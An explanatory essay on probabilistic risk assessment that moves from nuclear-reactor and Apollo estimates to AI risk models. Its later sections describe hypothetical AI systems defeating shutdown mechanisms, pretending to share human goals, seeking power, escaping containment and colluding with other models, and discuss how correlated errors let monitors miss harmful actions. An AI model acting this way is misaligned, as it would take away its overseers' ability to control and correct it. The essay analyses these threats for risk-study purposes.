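Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, doubt about a calculation could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. But they argue that when the calculated probability is already tiny, almost any alternative is higher, so doubt raises the estimate. This argument is convincing for a probability of 1 in a billion, but less so for a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000, because an analyst who makes many pessimistic choices can easily overestimate it.

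A more serious weakness is that both of the added inputs are guesses. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody is likely to find accurate values for them, but argue that crude ones are enough to change how we see some calculations. The table keeps the calculated risk at 1 in a million and varies the guesses. The entries are chances in a million.

| Chance that the assessment is flawed | Risk if flawed: 1 in 10,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 1,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 100 |
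|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 1 in 10 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |

Reasonable people could hold any of these views, and their answers would differ by a factor of 900. The formula can show that a figure of 1 in a million deserves little trust, but it can't provide a reliable replacement.

The same difficulty arose in WASH-1400 when the team estimated the chance that three neighboring control rods, which shut down the reactor, would all fail. Each rod had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. An optimistic model, in which the rods failed independently, gave 1 in a trillion. A pessimistic model, in which one rod failure in a hundred caused all three to fail, gave 1 in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two, 1 in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". The plain average, which gives each model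 a 50% chance of being right, is about 500 times higher. Even if the pessimistic model had only a 1% chance of being right, the answer would be 1 in 100 million, ten times the team's figure.

The guesses are less arbitrary when there is a record of similar systems. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir is first filled. If an engineer calculates a 1 in a million chance of failure for a new dam, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the calculation is worthless, falling back on the ordinary rate for dams gives a combined figure of about 1 in 29,000. Cross and Vesely's formula for new rockets has the same structure, with the record of early flights in place of the dam failure rate. NASA's allowance for unknown risk is also based on past systems. No such record exists for an accident that has never happened to anything comparable.

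The same approach can be tried on WASH-1400. Suppose a reader in 1978 gave it a 1 in 10 chance of being badly wrong, and assumed that in that case the true rate was near the limit set by experience, about 1 in 400 per reactor-year:

0.9 × 0.00005 + 0.1 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0003

This is 3 in 10,000, close to the rate of 2 to 2.7 in 10,000 since recorded for light-water reactors. The match depends on the guessed chance of error. A guess of 1 in 100 would have given only 0.75 in 10,000, but even that is closer to the record than the median of 0.5 in 10,000 taken at face value.

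Ord and colleagues recommend adding an independent argument for the same conclusion, because the disaster's probability is then underestimated only if both arguments are flawed. Two independent arguments that each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed have a 1 in 10,000 chance of both being flawed. Two risk assessments of the same plant are rarely that independent. Their analysts may use the same databases, handbook and list of hazards, just as redundant pumps may share a power supply. If a tenth of the flaws in one assessment also appear in the other, the beta-factor formula gives a 1 in 925 chance that both are flawed. The advisory committee was confident in 2000 that so many practitioners could not all have missed a major risk. Whether that confidence was justified depends on how much their methods and assumptions differed.

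## When have the assessments been too pessimistic?

Leaving out a scenario can only make an estimate too low, but analysts also make choices that raise their estimates. The best-known estimate that looks far too high comes from Apollo, the American Moon-landing program.

Haggai Cohen told IEEE Spectrum that when he was NASA's deputy chief engineer, the agency hired General Electric's office in Daytona Beach, Florida, to make a full numerical assessment of the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home. The answer was "less than 5 percent". NASA's administrator thought the figure could do "irreparable harm" if it became public, and he disbanded the effort.

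Seven Apollo crews set out to land on the Moon, and NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* counts six successful landings. Apollo 13 turned back after an oxygen tank exploded, and its crew survived. If each mission had a 5% chance of success, the chance of six or more successes in seven would be about 1 in 10 million. Counting the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967, as an eighth mission would raise that only to about 1 in 2.5 million. Six successes in seven are consistent with a true success rate between 48% and 99% (a 90% interval), so the 5% estimate was at least nine times too low if it applied to the missions that flew.

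### How solid is the Apollo figure?

Cohen told the story roughly 20 years after the event, and no published copy of the General Electric study seems to support the number. NASA introduced the episode with "Legend has it" in its 2002 guide to risk assessment and gave no figure, then called the early Apollo estimates "disappointingly low (and suspect)" in the second edition. Jones (2021), in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, repeats the 5% and adds another estimate from the period, that 30 astronauts would die for every three who came back.

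Documents from the time support parts of the story. NASA's *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* (1965) lists courses for reliability surveyors at Daytona Beach, and General Electric ran such courses for the Apollo office, so the contractor and the place fit. But the report also shows that in July 1965 NASA was still building reliability models at four levels, from subcontractors up to the whole mission, and planned to publish its first numerical predictions for the landing mission in the next quarterly report. *Reliability Prediction Activities in the Apollo Program*, a paper written during the program, describes such predictions as useful to designers. Cohen's remark that NASA "studiously stayed away" from numerical risk assessment therefore fits the years after Apollo better than the program itself.

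The 1965 report contains a success figure, but it is a target, not a prediction. NASA had set a reliability goal for each part of the spacecraft and rocket, and the contracts contained somewhat different goals.

| Part | NASA's program goal | Target after reconciling the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 0.95 | 0.907 |
| Second stage | 0.95 | 0.916 |
| Third stage | 0.95 | 0.941 |
| Instrument unit | 0.99 | 0.992 |
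| Command and service modules | 0.96 | 0.964 |
| Lunar module | 0.98 | 0.987 |
| All six multiplied together | 0.80 | 0.74 |

NASA printed the last figure as 0.73. Its goal for the whole mission was 0.90, so the program would have missed that goal even if every part had met its own. Small differences also compounded. The first stage's builder had assumed that each engine would work 999 times in 1,000, but the engine contract set a lower requirement. Because the stage had five engines, that difference alone lowered the target from 0.95 to 0.907, which implies a contract goal of about 0.99 per engine.

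If the true chance of success was 0.73, six or more successes in seven attempts would happen about 40% of the time, so the flight record gives no reason to call 0.73 too pessimistic.

Paté-Cornell and Dillon explain that the early predictions could have come out so much lower because analysts dealt with uncertainty by entering cautious failure rates for each subsystem instead of average ones. Suppose a mission needs 60 steps to go right. If each has a 99% chance of doing so, the mission's chance of success is 0.99^60, or 55%. An analyst who cautiously enters 95% for each step gets 0.95^60, or 4.6%. Each input is only modestly pessimistic, but the errors are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel out.

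The pessimistic Apollo estimate had lasting effects at NASA. Boyer (2018), a NASA risk analyst, writes that the agency dropped probabilistic risk assessment until after Challenger. Jones goes further and blames the abandonment of the Apollo analysis for the Shuttle's dangerous design, including its lack of a crew escape system. This claim is harder to accept because he also says the designers were trying to increase capability and cut costs, so they might have overridden a risk estimate anyway.

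The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated American reactors before the NRC, had a similar experience in the 1960s, when one estimate implied two major accidents a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors, or 1 in 500 per reactor-year. The commission did not publish the estimate and relied on qualitative safety rules instead. The estimated rate was close to the American record of one core damage accident in 432 reactor-years by the end of 1979, though about ten times the longer-run world rate for light-water reactors.

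### The industry's case on WASH-1400

Lewis and colleagues found errors in both directions in WASH-1400, but the power industry argued that the errors mostly made the risk look too high. In a report for EPRI, Science Applications compared the Lewis review with EPRI's own earlier reviews. It concluded that the WASH-1400 mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too narrow, and that at worst the study understated the risk by a factor of less than 4.

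Widening a lognormal distribution raises its mean if its median stays the same, so making both corrections lowers the median by more than the mean. Suppose the original estimate had a median of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year and an error factor of 5, so the top of its 90% range was 25 times the bottom. Its mean would be about 1 in 12,000. If we make that ratio 13 times larger, or 325, and cut the mean by a factor of 12, the median falls about 35-fold, to roughly 1 in 700,000. The top of the new range is then about 1 in 39,000, which is below the old median.

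The later record is hard to reconcile with the claim that the mean was too high. Light-water reactors have had two separate core damage accidents, at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years. If the rate had been the corrected mean of 1 in 150,000 per reactor-year, the chance of two or more would have been under 1%. Even at the top of the corrected range, it would have been only about 1 in 10. The claim that the error bars were too narrow has held up much better.

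### Lellouche, Parry and the missing accidents

Gerald Lellouche of EPRI tried to settle the matter using operating experience. In *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), he counted no core melts in any of three sets of reactors: American commercial light-water reactors, those worldwide, and those worldwide plus the US Navy's reactors.

A record without accidents gives an upper limit on the accident rate, and the limit falls as the record gets longer. If nothing has happened in T reactor-years, the limit at confidence level c is −ln(1 − c) / T, which is 0.69/T at 50% and 3.0/T at 95%. Lellouche extended the accident-free record to 2000 and compared the limits with WASH-1400's figures. He concluded that the core melt probability "cannot be an underestimation", but he also concluded that the median could not be low by more than a factor of 4, which leaves room for an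 underestimate.

Gareth Parry objected in a letter to the same journal, Parry (1981), *Comments on "WASH-1400"*. He argued that the spread in WASH-1400's inputs mixed two kinds of uncertainty. Some rates had a single true value that nobody knew, while others differed from plant to plant. Lellouche had treated all plants as identical, so his limits and the WASH-1400 range did not measure the same thing. Parry also objected that assuming no accidents until 2000 shows only that the assumption is consistent with WASH-1400, and does not help determine whether the estimate is valid.

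In his reply, printed with the letter, Lellouche conceded that the plants were probably not identical. But with fewer than 300 plants and no accidents, he thought treating them as identical was the only reasonable assumption, and he noted that complex systems often fail at a nearly constant rate even when their parts differ widely. He also said he had only called WASH-1400 conservative, not accurate.

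In a separate note dated the same day, he corrected his own result. The factor of 4 held for confidence levels below 75% but not at 95%. Someone who takes the 95% limit, 3.0/T, as the true rate should expect an accident after T/3 more reactor-years. Once that accident happens, the formula for one event in 1.33T reactor-years gives a new limit of 3.6/T. The limit rises with more experience, so it was a mistake to assume that it would hold or fall. At 50% confidence the same steps lower the limit from 0.693/T to 0.687/T, and the problem does not arise.

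Parry was right about what could be learned from the record, because 2,000 reactor-years without an accident would be only slightly less likely at WASH-1400's median rate than at a rate 12 times lower. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, operators would need about 60,000 reactor-years without an accident, several times what they have accumulated so far.

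The record also turned out to include core damage. Both men wrote in 1981, before engineers had put a camera inside the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island and long before they established that much of its core had melted. Lellouche's assumption about the future held up better than his count of past accidents, since no other light-water reactor had a core damage accident until 2011.

### Surry and Peach Bottom, fifteen years later

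A better test of WASH-1400's pessimism is to analyze the same plants again. WASH-1400 examined two, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), often called NUREG-1150, analyzed both and three others, and was published after two drafts and several rounds of outside review. Its chapter *Perspectives on Frequency of Core Damage* compares the old and new results for accidents that start inside the plant.

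The median core damage frequency fell at both plants, more so at Peach Bottom, but the old and new uncertainty ranges for each plant still overlapped considerably.

| | Surry | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Main accidents in WASH-1400 | Loss of coolant through leaks and breaks | Failure to shut down after a disturbance, and long-term failure to remove heat from the core |
| Main accidents in 1990 | Station blackout | Station blackout |
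| What raised the estimate | Leaks from the seals of the coolant pumps, which made small losses of coolant ten times as frequent | Dependencies between systems and shared causes that analysts had known less about in 1975 |
| What lowered it | New pipes connecting the water supplies of the site's two reactors | Venting the containment building, cooling the core after containment fails, better shutdown equipment and simulations |

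The entry for shared causes at Peach Bottom comes from the NRC's general account of what analysts had learned since 1975. That account does not give the amount that shared causes added there.

At Surry, the estimate fell even though one of its inputs rose tenfold. Pipes connecting the two reactors let the crew supply one with water and pumping capacity from the other. If small leaks start ten times as often, but this backup supply fails only 1 time in 50 when the crew needs it, the frequency of core damage from those leaks drops to a fifth of its earlier value. This reduction doesn't apply if an earthquake or flood disables both reactors at once.

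At Peach Bottom, more of the drop in estimated risk came from changes in the analysis. WASH-1400 did not count any recovery during an accident except restoring electrical power. By 1990, analysts accepted that the crew could release pressure from the containment building and that some cooling might continue even if the building failed. In newer simulations, a reactor that failed to shut down also produced less power than in older ones, which left more time to use low-pressure pumps. The blackout risk was low partly because two reactors shared four diesel generators and a maintenance program had cut the generators' failure rate by a factor of ten.

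The comparison partly supports the industry's case. WASH-1400 was too pessimistic about some accident sequences at these plants, but it also missed the risk from pump-seal failures. Some of the fall reflects plants that had become safer, and the NRC credited changes in equipment and procedures for the reduction. Both sets of figures are calculations, so the lower result in 1990 does not prove that the higher one was wrong.

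The NRC advised readers to treat any figure below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year with care, because the study had left out some kinds of accident. For Grand Gulf in Mississippi, the median estimate was about 1 in a million, but the 95th percentile was above 1 in 100,000.

### Cautious assumptions and unplanned repairs

Regulators have good reason to make pessimistic assumptions when they decide whether a design is acceptable, because a reactor that passes with a low estimate of pump performance and a high estimate of heat should also pass under real conditions. But an analyst who carries those assumptions into a risk assessment gets a number that is neither a best estimate nor a reliable upper limit, because other inputs are realistic and some scenarios are missing. Paté-Cornell and Dillon say that mixing cautious and realistic inputs makes the results "meaningless and possibly counterproductive".

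Pessimistic estimates can also misdirect money. Suppose fires cause core damage once in 100,000 years and pipe breaks once in 200,000. If an analyst uses the realistic figure for fires but multiplies the one for pipe breaks by five to be safe, pipe breaks appear two and a half times as dangerous as fires, when they are really half as dangerous. An owner who trusts that ranking will spend too much on pipes.

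Assessments can also be too pessimistic because they leave out what people do after something breaks. Risk analysts often omit unplanned repairs because it is hard to estimate their probability. During Apollo 13, the crew lived in the lunar module for several days and used it to steer the joined spacecraft home. According to *Apollo 11 Moon Landing Carried Big Risks for Astronauts, NASA*, a Space.com article, the docking mechanism was strong enough to allow this because NASA had thought through many such emergencies in advance.

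The 1965 reliability report had already included part of this rescue. Its mission profile assumed that, on the way to the Moon, the lunar module's descent engine could back up the main spacecraft's engine for a return to Earth. Such escape routes explain why the reliability targets implied a 0.73 chance of mission success but a 0.96 chance of crew survival, which means the crew would survive about six of every seven failed missions. Leaving the backup engine out of the model would have lowered the estimated chance of survival.

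Analysts can also give too much credit for recovery. Crews may have less time than the analyst assumes, or the failure may have disabled the equipment they would use. The two teams that studied the Browns Ferry fire used different probabilities for such recovery steps, and their estimates differed by a factor of a hundred.

### When the assessment changes the plant

An assessment can also look too pessimistic because people acted on its findings. The NRC described risk assessments as "snapshots in time". Surry and Peach Bottom both changed equipment and procedures to improve safety between the two studies. For Zion, a plant in Illinois, the 1990 report gives a second mean core damage frequency that accounts for recent modifications.

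Suppose an assessment correctly finds that a type of reactor has a core damage frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year, mostly because of one weak valve. The owners replace the valve, and the frequency drops to 1 in 10,000. A hundred such reactors then run for 20 years. We would expect two accidents at the original frequency, but at the new one there is an 82% chance of none. Someone who compared the first estimate with an accident-free record would probably call it too pessimistic, though it was right about the reactors before the owners replaced the valve.

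A fair test would compare each estimate only with the operating time before the fix. That period is usually short because owners repair serious weaknesses quickly, so it seldom contains enough accidents to test the estimate. Precursors from that period are more useful.

Repairs also make the next assessment underestimate the risk by a larger factor, because owners can only fix the weaknesses that somebody has found. If a reactor has a true core damage frequency of 12 in 100,000 per year and the assessment finds 10 of those 12, the calculated frequency is too low by a factor of 1.2. If the owner then reduces the contribution of the known weaknesses from 10 to 1, the calculated frequency falls to 1 in 100,000, while the true frequency falls to 3 in 100,000. The reactor is four times safer, but the assessment is now too low by a factor of 3.

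## How have fault trees been applied to AI, and do AI safeguards share causes of failure?

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a disaster that has never happened. The top event is a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction, caused by an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Six conditions must all hold for it to occur:

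- An AI can in principle improve itself until it becomes superintelligent.
- People build an AI that is able to start this process.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains enough power to dominate the world.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Barrett and Baum divided some of these conditions further but assigned no probabilities, because many of the values were highly uncertain. They also labeled one gate "AND/OR?" because they were unsure how to combine the failures of four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in before the AI starts improving itself, such as goals that stay the same as it changes. The gate should be AND if any one measure is enough, since all four would then have to fail, and OR if all four are necessary, since one failure would then be enough.

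The choice of gate can matter more than the probabilities. If each of four measures independently fails 1 time in 5, the chance of overall failure is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, with an AND gate and 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, with an OR gate.

The six conditions can also share causes. Barrett and Baum note that if an AI improves itself very quickly, people have no time to keep up with it or correct its goals along the way, so speed affects both containment and goal safety. Suppose fast and slow improvement are equally likely, and each of these two protections fails 90% of the time if improvement is fast and 30% if it is slow, independently of the other at a given speed. Each fails 60% of the time on average, and multiplying the averages gives a 36% chance that both fail. The correct figure is 45%. This error is much smaller than the factor of 11 for the backup pumps, because protections that fail most of the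 time often fail together anyway.

### Adapting risk assessment to AI systems

Barrett and Baum thought analyzing these pathways was not fundamentally different from analyzing other technological disasters. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, saw larger differences. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network this way. AI systems also change with retraining and new releases, and they can fail in ways that no analyst put in the diagram.

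Their framework therefore has no single top event. Assessors work through a list of a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the areas of society it could affect. They trace paths from these features to harms and back again. They use test results, theory and judgment to estimate each path's likelihood and severity within broad bands, such as factors of ten, and record their assumptions. A software workbook then combines the estimates into a report card of risk levels.

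When data are this sparse, probability ranges reflect the uncertainty better than precise figures do, but the uncertainty grows as the ranges for successive steps are multiplied. If an assessor puts the probability of each of three steps between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the product lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that most quantitative models of AI risk assume their inputs are independent. It calls this assumption "rarely justified", partly because AI abilities tend to improve together. A system that is good at one step of a cyberattack is probably good at the others. Modeling the correlations is laborious, since five inputs have 10 pairs to consider and ten inputs have 45. Many current models may also give lower bounds on the risk, because they cover only some of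 the possible scenarios.

### An estimate of the chance of losing control

A preprint posted in June 2026 gives a full numerical estimate for the top event "loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070". A fault tree connects six threats to this event, and an event tree connects the event to six consequences. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three safeguards. Its contribution to the top event is its starting probability multiplied by the failure probability of each safeguard.

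| Threat | Starting probability | Chance that each safeguard fails | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself out of control | 15% | 60%, 40%, 45% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 50%, 55%, 40% | 2.0% |
| AI pretends to share human goals | 20% | 60%, 50%, 45% | 2.7% |
| Wrong values become permanent | 12% | 55%, 50%, 45% | 1.5% |
| AI defeats shutdown mechanisms | 14% | 65%, 60%, 40% | 2.2% |
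| People misuse AI as a weapon | 10% | 45%, 55% | 2.5% |

The contributions add up to about 12.4%. The analysts gave every input a range, drew random values from the ranges 1,000 times, and got a median of 12.8% with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%.

That interval is far too narrow because the simulation drew each input independently. An analyst who is too optimistic about one threat is probably too optimistic about the others. In the preprint's sensitivity test, moving only the six starting probabilities to the bottom or top of their ranges changes the result to 8.2% or 17.9%, both well outside the interval. Moving every input in the table the same way gives 4% or 30%.

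The analysts also assumed that the safeguards fail independently, and they acknowledged that this could understate the risk. Safeguards cannot all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails, so the worst case for each threat is its starting probability times the lowest failure probability in its row of the table. These worst cases add up to 38%, three times the published figure. Dependence can raise the total at most threefold because the analysts assumed weak safeguards, each failing about half the time. If each safeguard failed 1 time in 100, dependence could raise the risk in a row with three safeguards by a factor of up to 10,000.

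The inputs are a greater weakness. The analysts took them from books, surveys, reports and online discussions, and they often note that a source gives no such figure and that they inferred one. Some inputs come from Joseph Carlsmith's chained estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, and others from Toby Ord's figure of 1 in 10 for catastrophe from unaligned AI. The analysts cite the agreement between their result and expert estimates as support, but this is weak evidence because some of the same experts supplied the inputs.

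The preprint also gives a misleading "expected severity" of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10. Its formula multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control, so the figure doesn't support the preprint's conclusion that safeguards would keep the average harm low to moderate even if people lost control. Without that factor, the total is about 14, which exceeds the scale because it adds up six consequences that could happen together. For the most severe consequence, human disempowerment or extinction, all three safeguards fail in 23% of cases where control is lost, so the model implies a chance of about 3% by 2070.

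### Do alignment methods fail under the same conditions?

Developers hope that several imperfect methods together will be enough to align AI systems, meaning to make them pursue the goals people intend. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on whether the methods fail independently. If ten methods each fail 1 time in 10, all ten fail together 1 time in 10 billion when their failures are independent, but 1 time in 10 when their failures always coincide.

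In an intermediate case, with a beta factor of 0.1, only a tenth of each method's failures have a cause common to all ten. All ten methods then fail together about 1 time in 100, which is 100 million times as often as if their failures were independent.

Dung and Mai examined seven methods:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses ratings by another model, which follows written principles.
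- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and changes the internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems and trains the next system on the combined result.

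They then asked which of seven conditions could make each method fail. A "yes" in the table means the condition gives the method a non-negligible chance of failing.

| Method | Developers won't pay its cost | Very high or sudden gains in ability | Early deception by the model | Collusion between models | Broad misbehavior after narrow training | Judging work is no easier than doing it | Training generalizes badly |
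|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

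The written argument is more pessimistic than this table in places. It lists deception and collusion as threats to iterated amplification, and capability gains as a threat to Scientist AI.

Five conditions could each make all three of the cheap methods (RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training) fail, so combining them adds little protection against those conditions. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since bad generalization is the only condition that clearly threatens both, but nobody has shown that debate works in a highly capable general system. One developer also could not combine all the methods, because Scientist AI needs a different kind of system, and debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its goals in the same process.

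The analysis resembles an engineer's list of possible shared causes and does not measure how often they occur. Dung and Mai relied on theoretical argument and call their work exploratory. They also left out monitoring and other controls on already trained models, and these controls might fail under different conditions. To turn the table into probabilities, an analyst would need to know how often each condition occurs and how often each method fails under it.

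### Do different models make the same mistakes?

There are better data on the narrower question of whether AI models make the same mistakes. Developers often use one model to check another, which helps most if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

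Later studies also found correlated errors between model families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested how well models judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as for judges within Google's Gemini family (0.40). *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that errors were more correlated between model families (0.60) than within them (0.48), but the difference disappeared after adjusting for the models' abilities and the subject matter.

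To compare this with the reactor figures, suppose two judges each err 1 time in 10 and their errors have a correlation of 0.42. The chance that both err is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.42 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.048

or nearly five times the chance under independence. The beta factor that gives the same result is about 0.45. For pairs of parts in American reactors, beta was between 0.03 and 0.09.

Adding more judges soon stops helping. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

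k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. The best single judge did as well as the whole panel or better.

Correlated errors also affect risk models, because some analysts use language models in place of scarce human experts to estimate probabilities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

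Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models can still understate how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 0.11%, a thirtieth of that. On a harder set of 200 questions, all 15 were wrong on 3%, while the prediction was 0.5%. The gap remained when the researchers kept only one model per company. Reactor analysts had the opposite problem with the basic beta factor, which overstates how often a shared cause disables a whole group.

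Some of these joint failures may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly will be marked wrong. A few impossible questions would also make models fail together. Failures of either kind are weak evidence about whether two safeguards would miss the same dangerous action.

The harm from shared errors also depends on how people combine the models' answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. If a person reviewed every question on which the models disagreed, a unanimous wrong answer would therefore get through at most 1.6% of the time. But that person could also have to review many questions that most models had answered correctly, and people may stop using a safeguard with too many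 false alarms.

### What an AI beta factor would need

An AI equivalent of the reactor failure records would have to define what counts as a failure, such as a monitor missing a harmful action, and list the outcome for every safeguard in each case. Testing the safeguards separately gives the failure rate of each one but not the chance that one fails when another already has.

The record would also have to be long. If each of two safeguards fails 1 time in 1,000 and 5% of those failures are shared, both fail for a shared reason once in 20,000 cases. Seeing ten such failures would take about 200,000 cases. Developers often release new models and change their safeguards, so a large part of the data could be out of date before there was enough. Reactor analysts faced a milder version of this problem when they dropped the failures of the early 1980s from their estimates.

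Errors on test questions are the nearest substitute so far. If a typical model among the 15 got 10% of the questions wrong, all the other models would share about a third of its errors. That fraction is roughly a beta factor for the group. But these are errors on test questions, and Jackson and colleagues report that the record for catastrophic AI risks is poor. The catastrophes have not happened, and near misses are not well documented.

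Until better data exist, an analyst can at least try a range of beta factors. Suppose two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100. With a beta factor of 0.05, typical of reactor parts, both fail 1 time in 1,700. With a beta factor of 0.5, close to the figure for AI judges, both fail 1 time in 200.

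## Does the engineering record show that chained estimates of AI catastrophe are too low?

The loss-of-control preprint took some of its inputs from an older and better-known chained estimate, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that people did not mean them to have. He defines an existential catastrophe roughly as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity. Extinction would count, and so could a permanent loss of control.

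He divided the story into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened.

| Step (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand what power would gain them, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
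| Systems that would not seek unintended power are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called these numbers unstable. His low-end and high-end values gave products from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. More confidence that advanced AI was coming could not explain the whole increase, because the product would be only 9.9% even if the first two steps were certain. He had probably also become more worried about the later steps, or about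 routes to catastrophe outside the chain.

An engineer would draw this chain as one branch of an event tree. Light-water reactors have had core damage four or five times as often as the median estimate in WASH-1400. If the same correction applied to Carlsmith's first estimate, it would rise from 5% to 20–25%.

### The charge and the reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argues that anyone can make almost any event look unlikely by listing enough stages and multiplying their probabilities. He says people do not update far enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities close to 100%. The multiplication itself is valid, because P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) for any three events, so any error must lie in the stages or in the numbers.

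Yudkowsky's example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him about a 50% chance at each, or roughly 2% overall. After Trump passed the first four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later and more guarded account of the argument, adds that Trump skipped the sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, because he had already won enough delegates at the fifth.

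This is a single case, and Yudkowsky picked it because the forecast had failed. He concedes that a low figure in August 2015 might not have been crazy. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence of Silver's mistake than the nomination itself, but it overstates that mistake. Traders in the markets knew how Trump had passed the first four stages, by what margins and against which rivals, while Silver's figure had to cover every way he might have passed them.

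In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman defended chained estimates after Yudkowsky called one of his an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death for later revival, would work for him. He answered that all his probabilities were conditional. For instance, he gave a low probability to the failure "it is too expensive to run me in simulation" because a society that had got that far would very likely have cheap and powerful computers. He agreed that this kind of imagining is hard, and that the difficulty is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

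Kaufman's main evidence for the method came from business. Companies routinely estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps by multiplying the rates for each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. The example supports the arithmetic more than it supports Carlsmith's inputs, because a company can count how many people get through each step, as engineers can count pump failures, and nobody can do that for the steps to an AI catastrophe.

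### A hidden cause behind four steps

Insufficient updating can have a large effect. Suppose a catastrophe needs four steps, and that we are equally likely to live in a "hard" world or an "easy" one. The hard world might be one in which controlling advanced AI is technically very difficult. Each step happens with probability 0.9 in the hard world and 0.1 in the easy world, and the steps are independent within either world.

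Taken alone, each step has a probability of 0.5. Multiplying the four gives 6%. The correct figure is

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.33

or 33%, five times as high. The two calculations differ because every step that happens is evidence for the hard world.

| Step | Probability taken alone | Chance that the world is hard, after the earlier steps | Correct probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
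| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 90% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 98.8% | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 99.9% | 0.90 |
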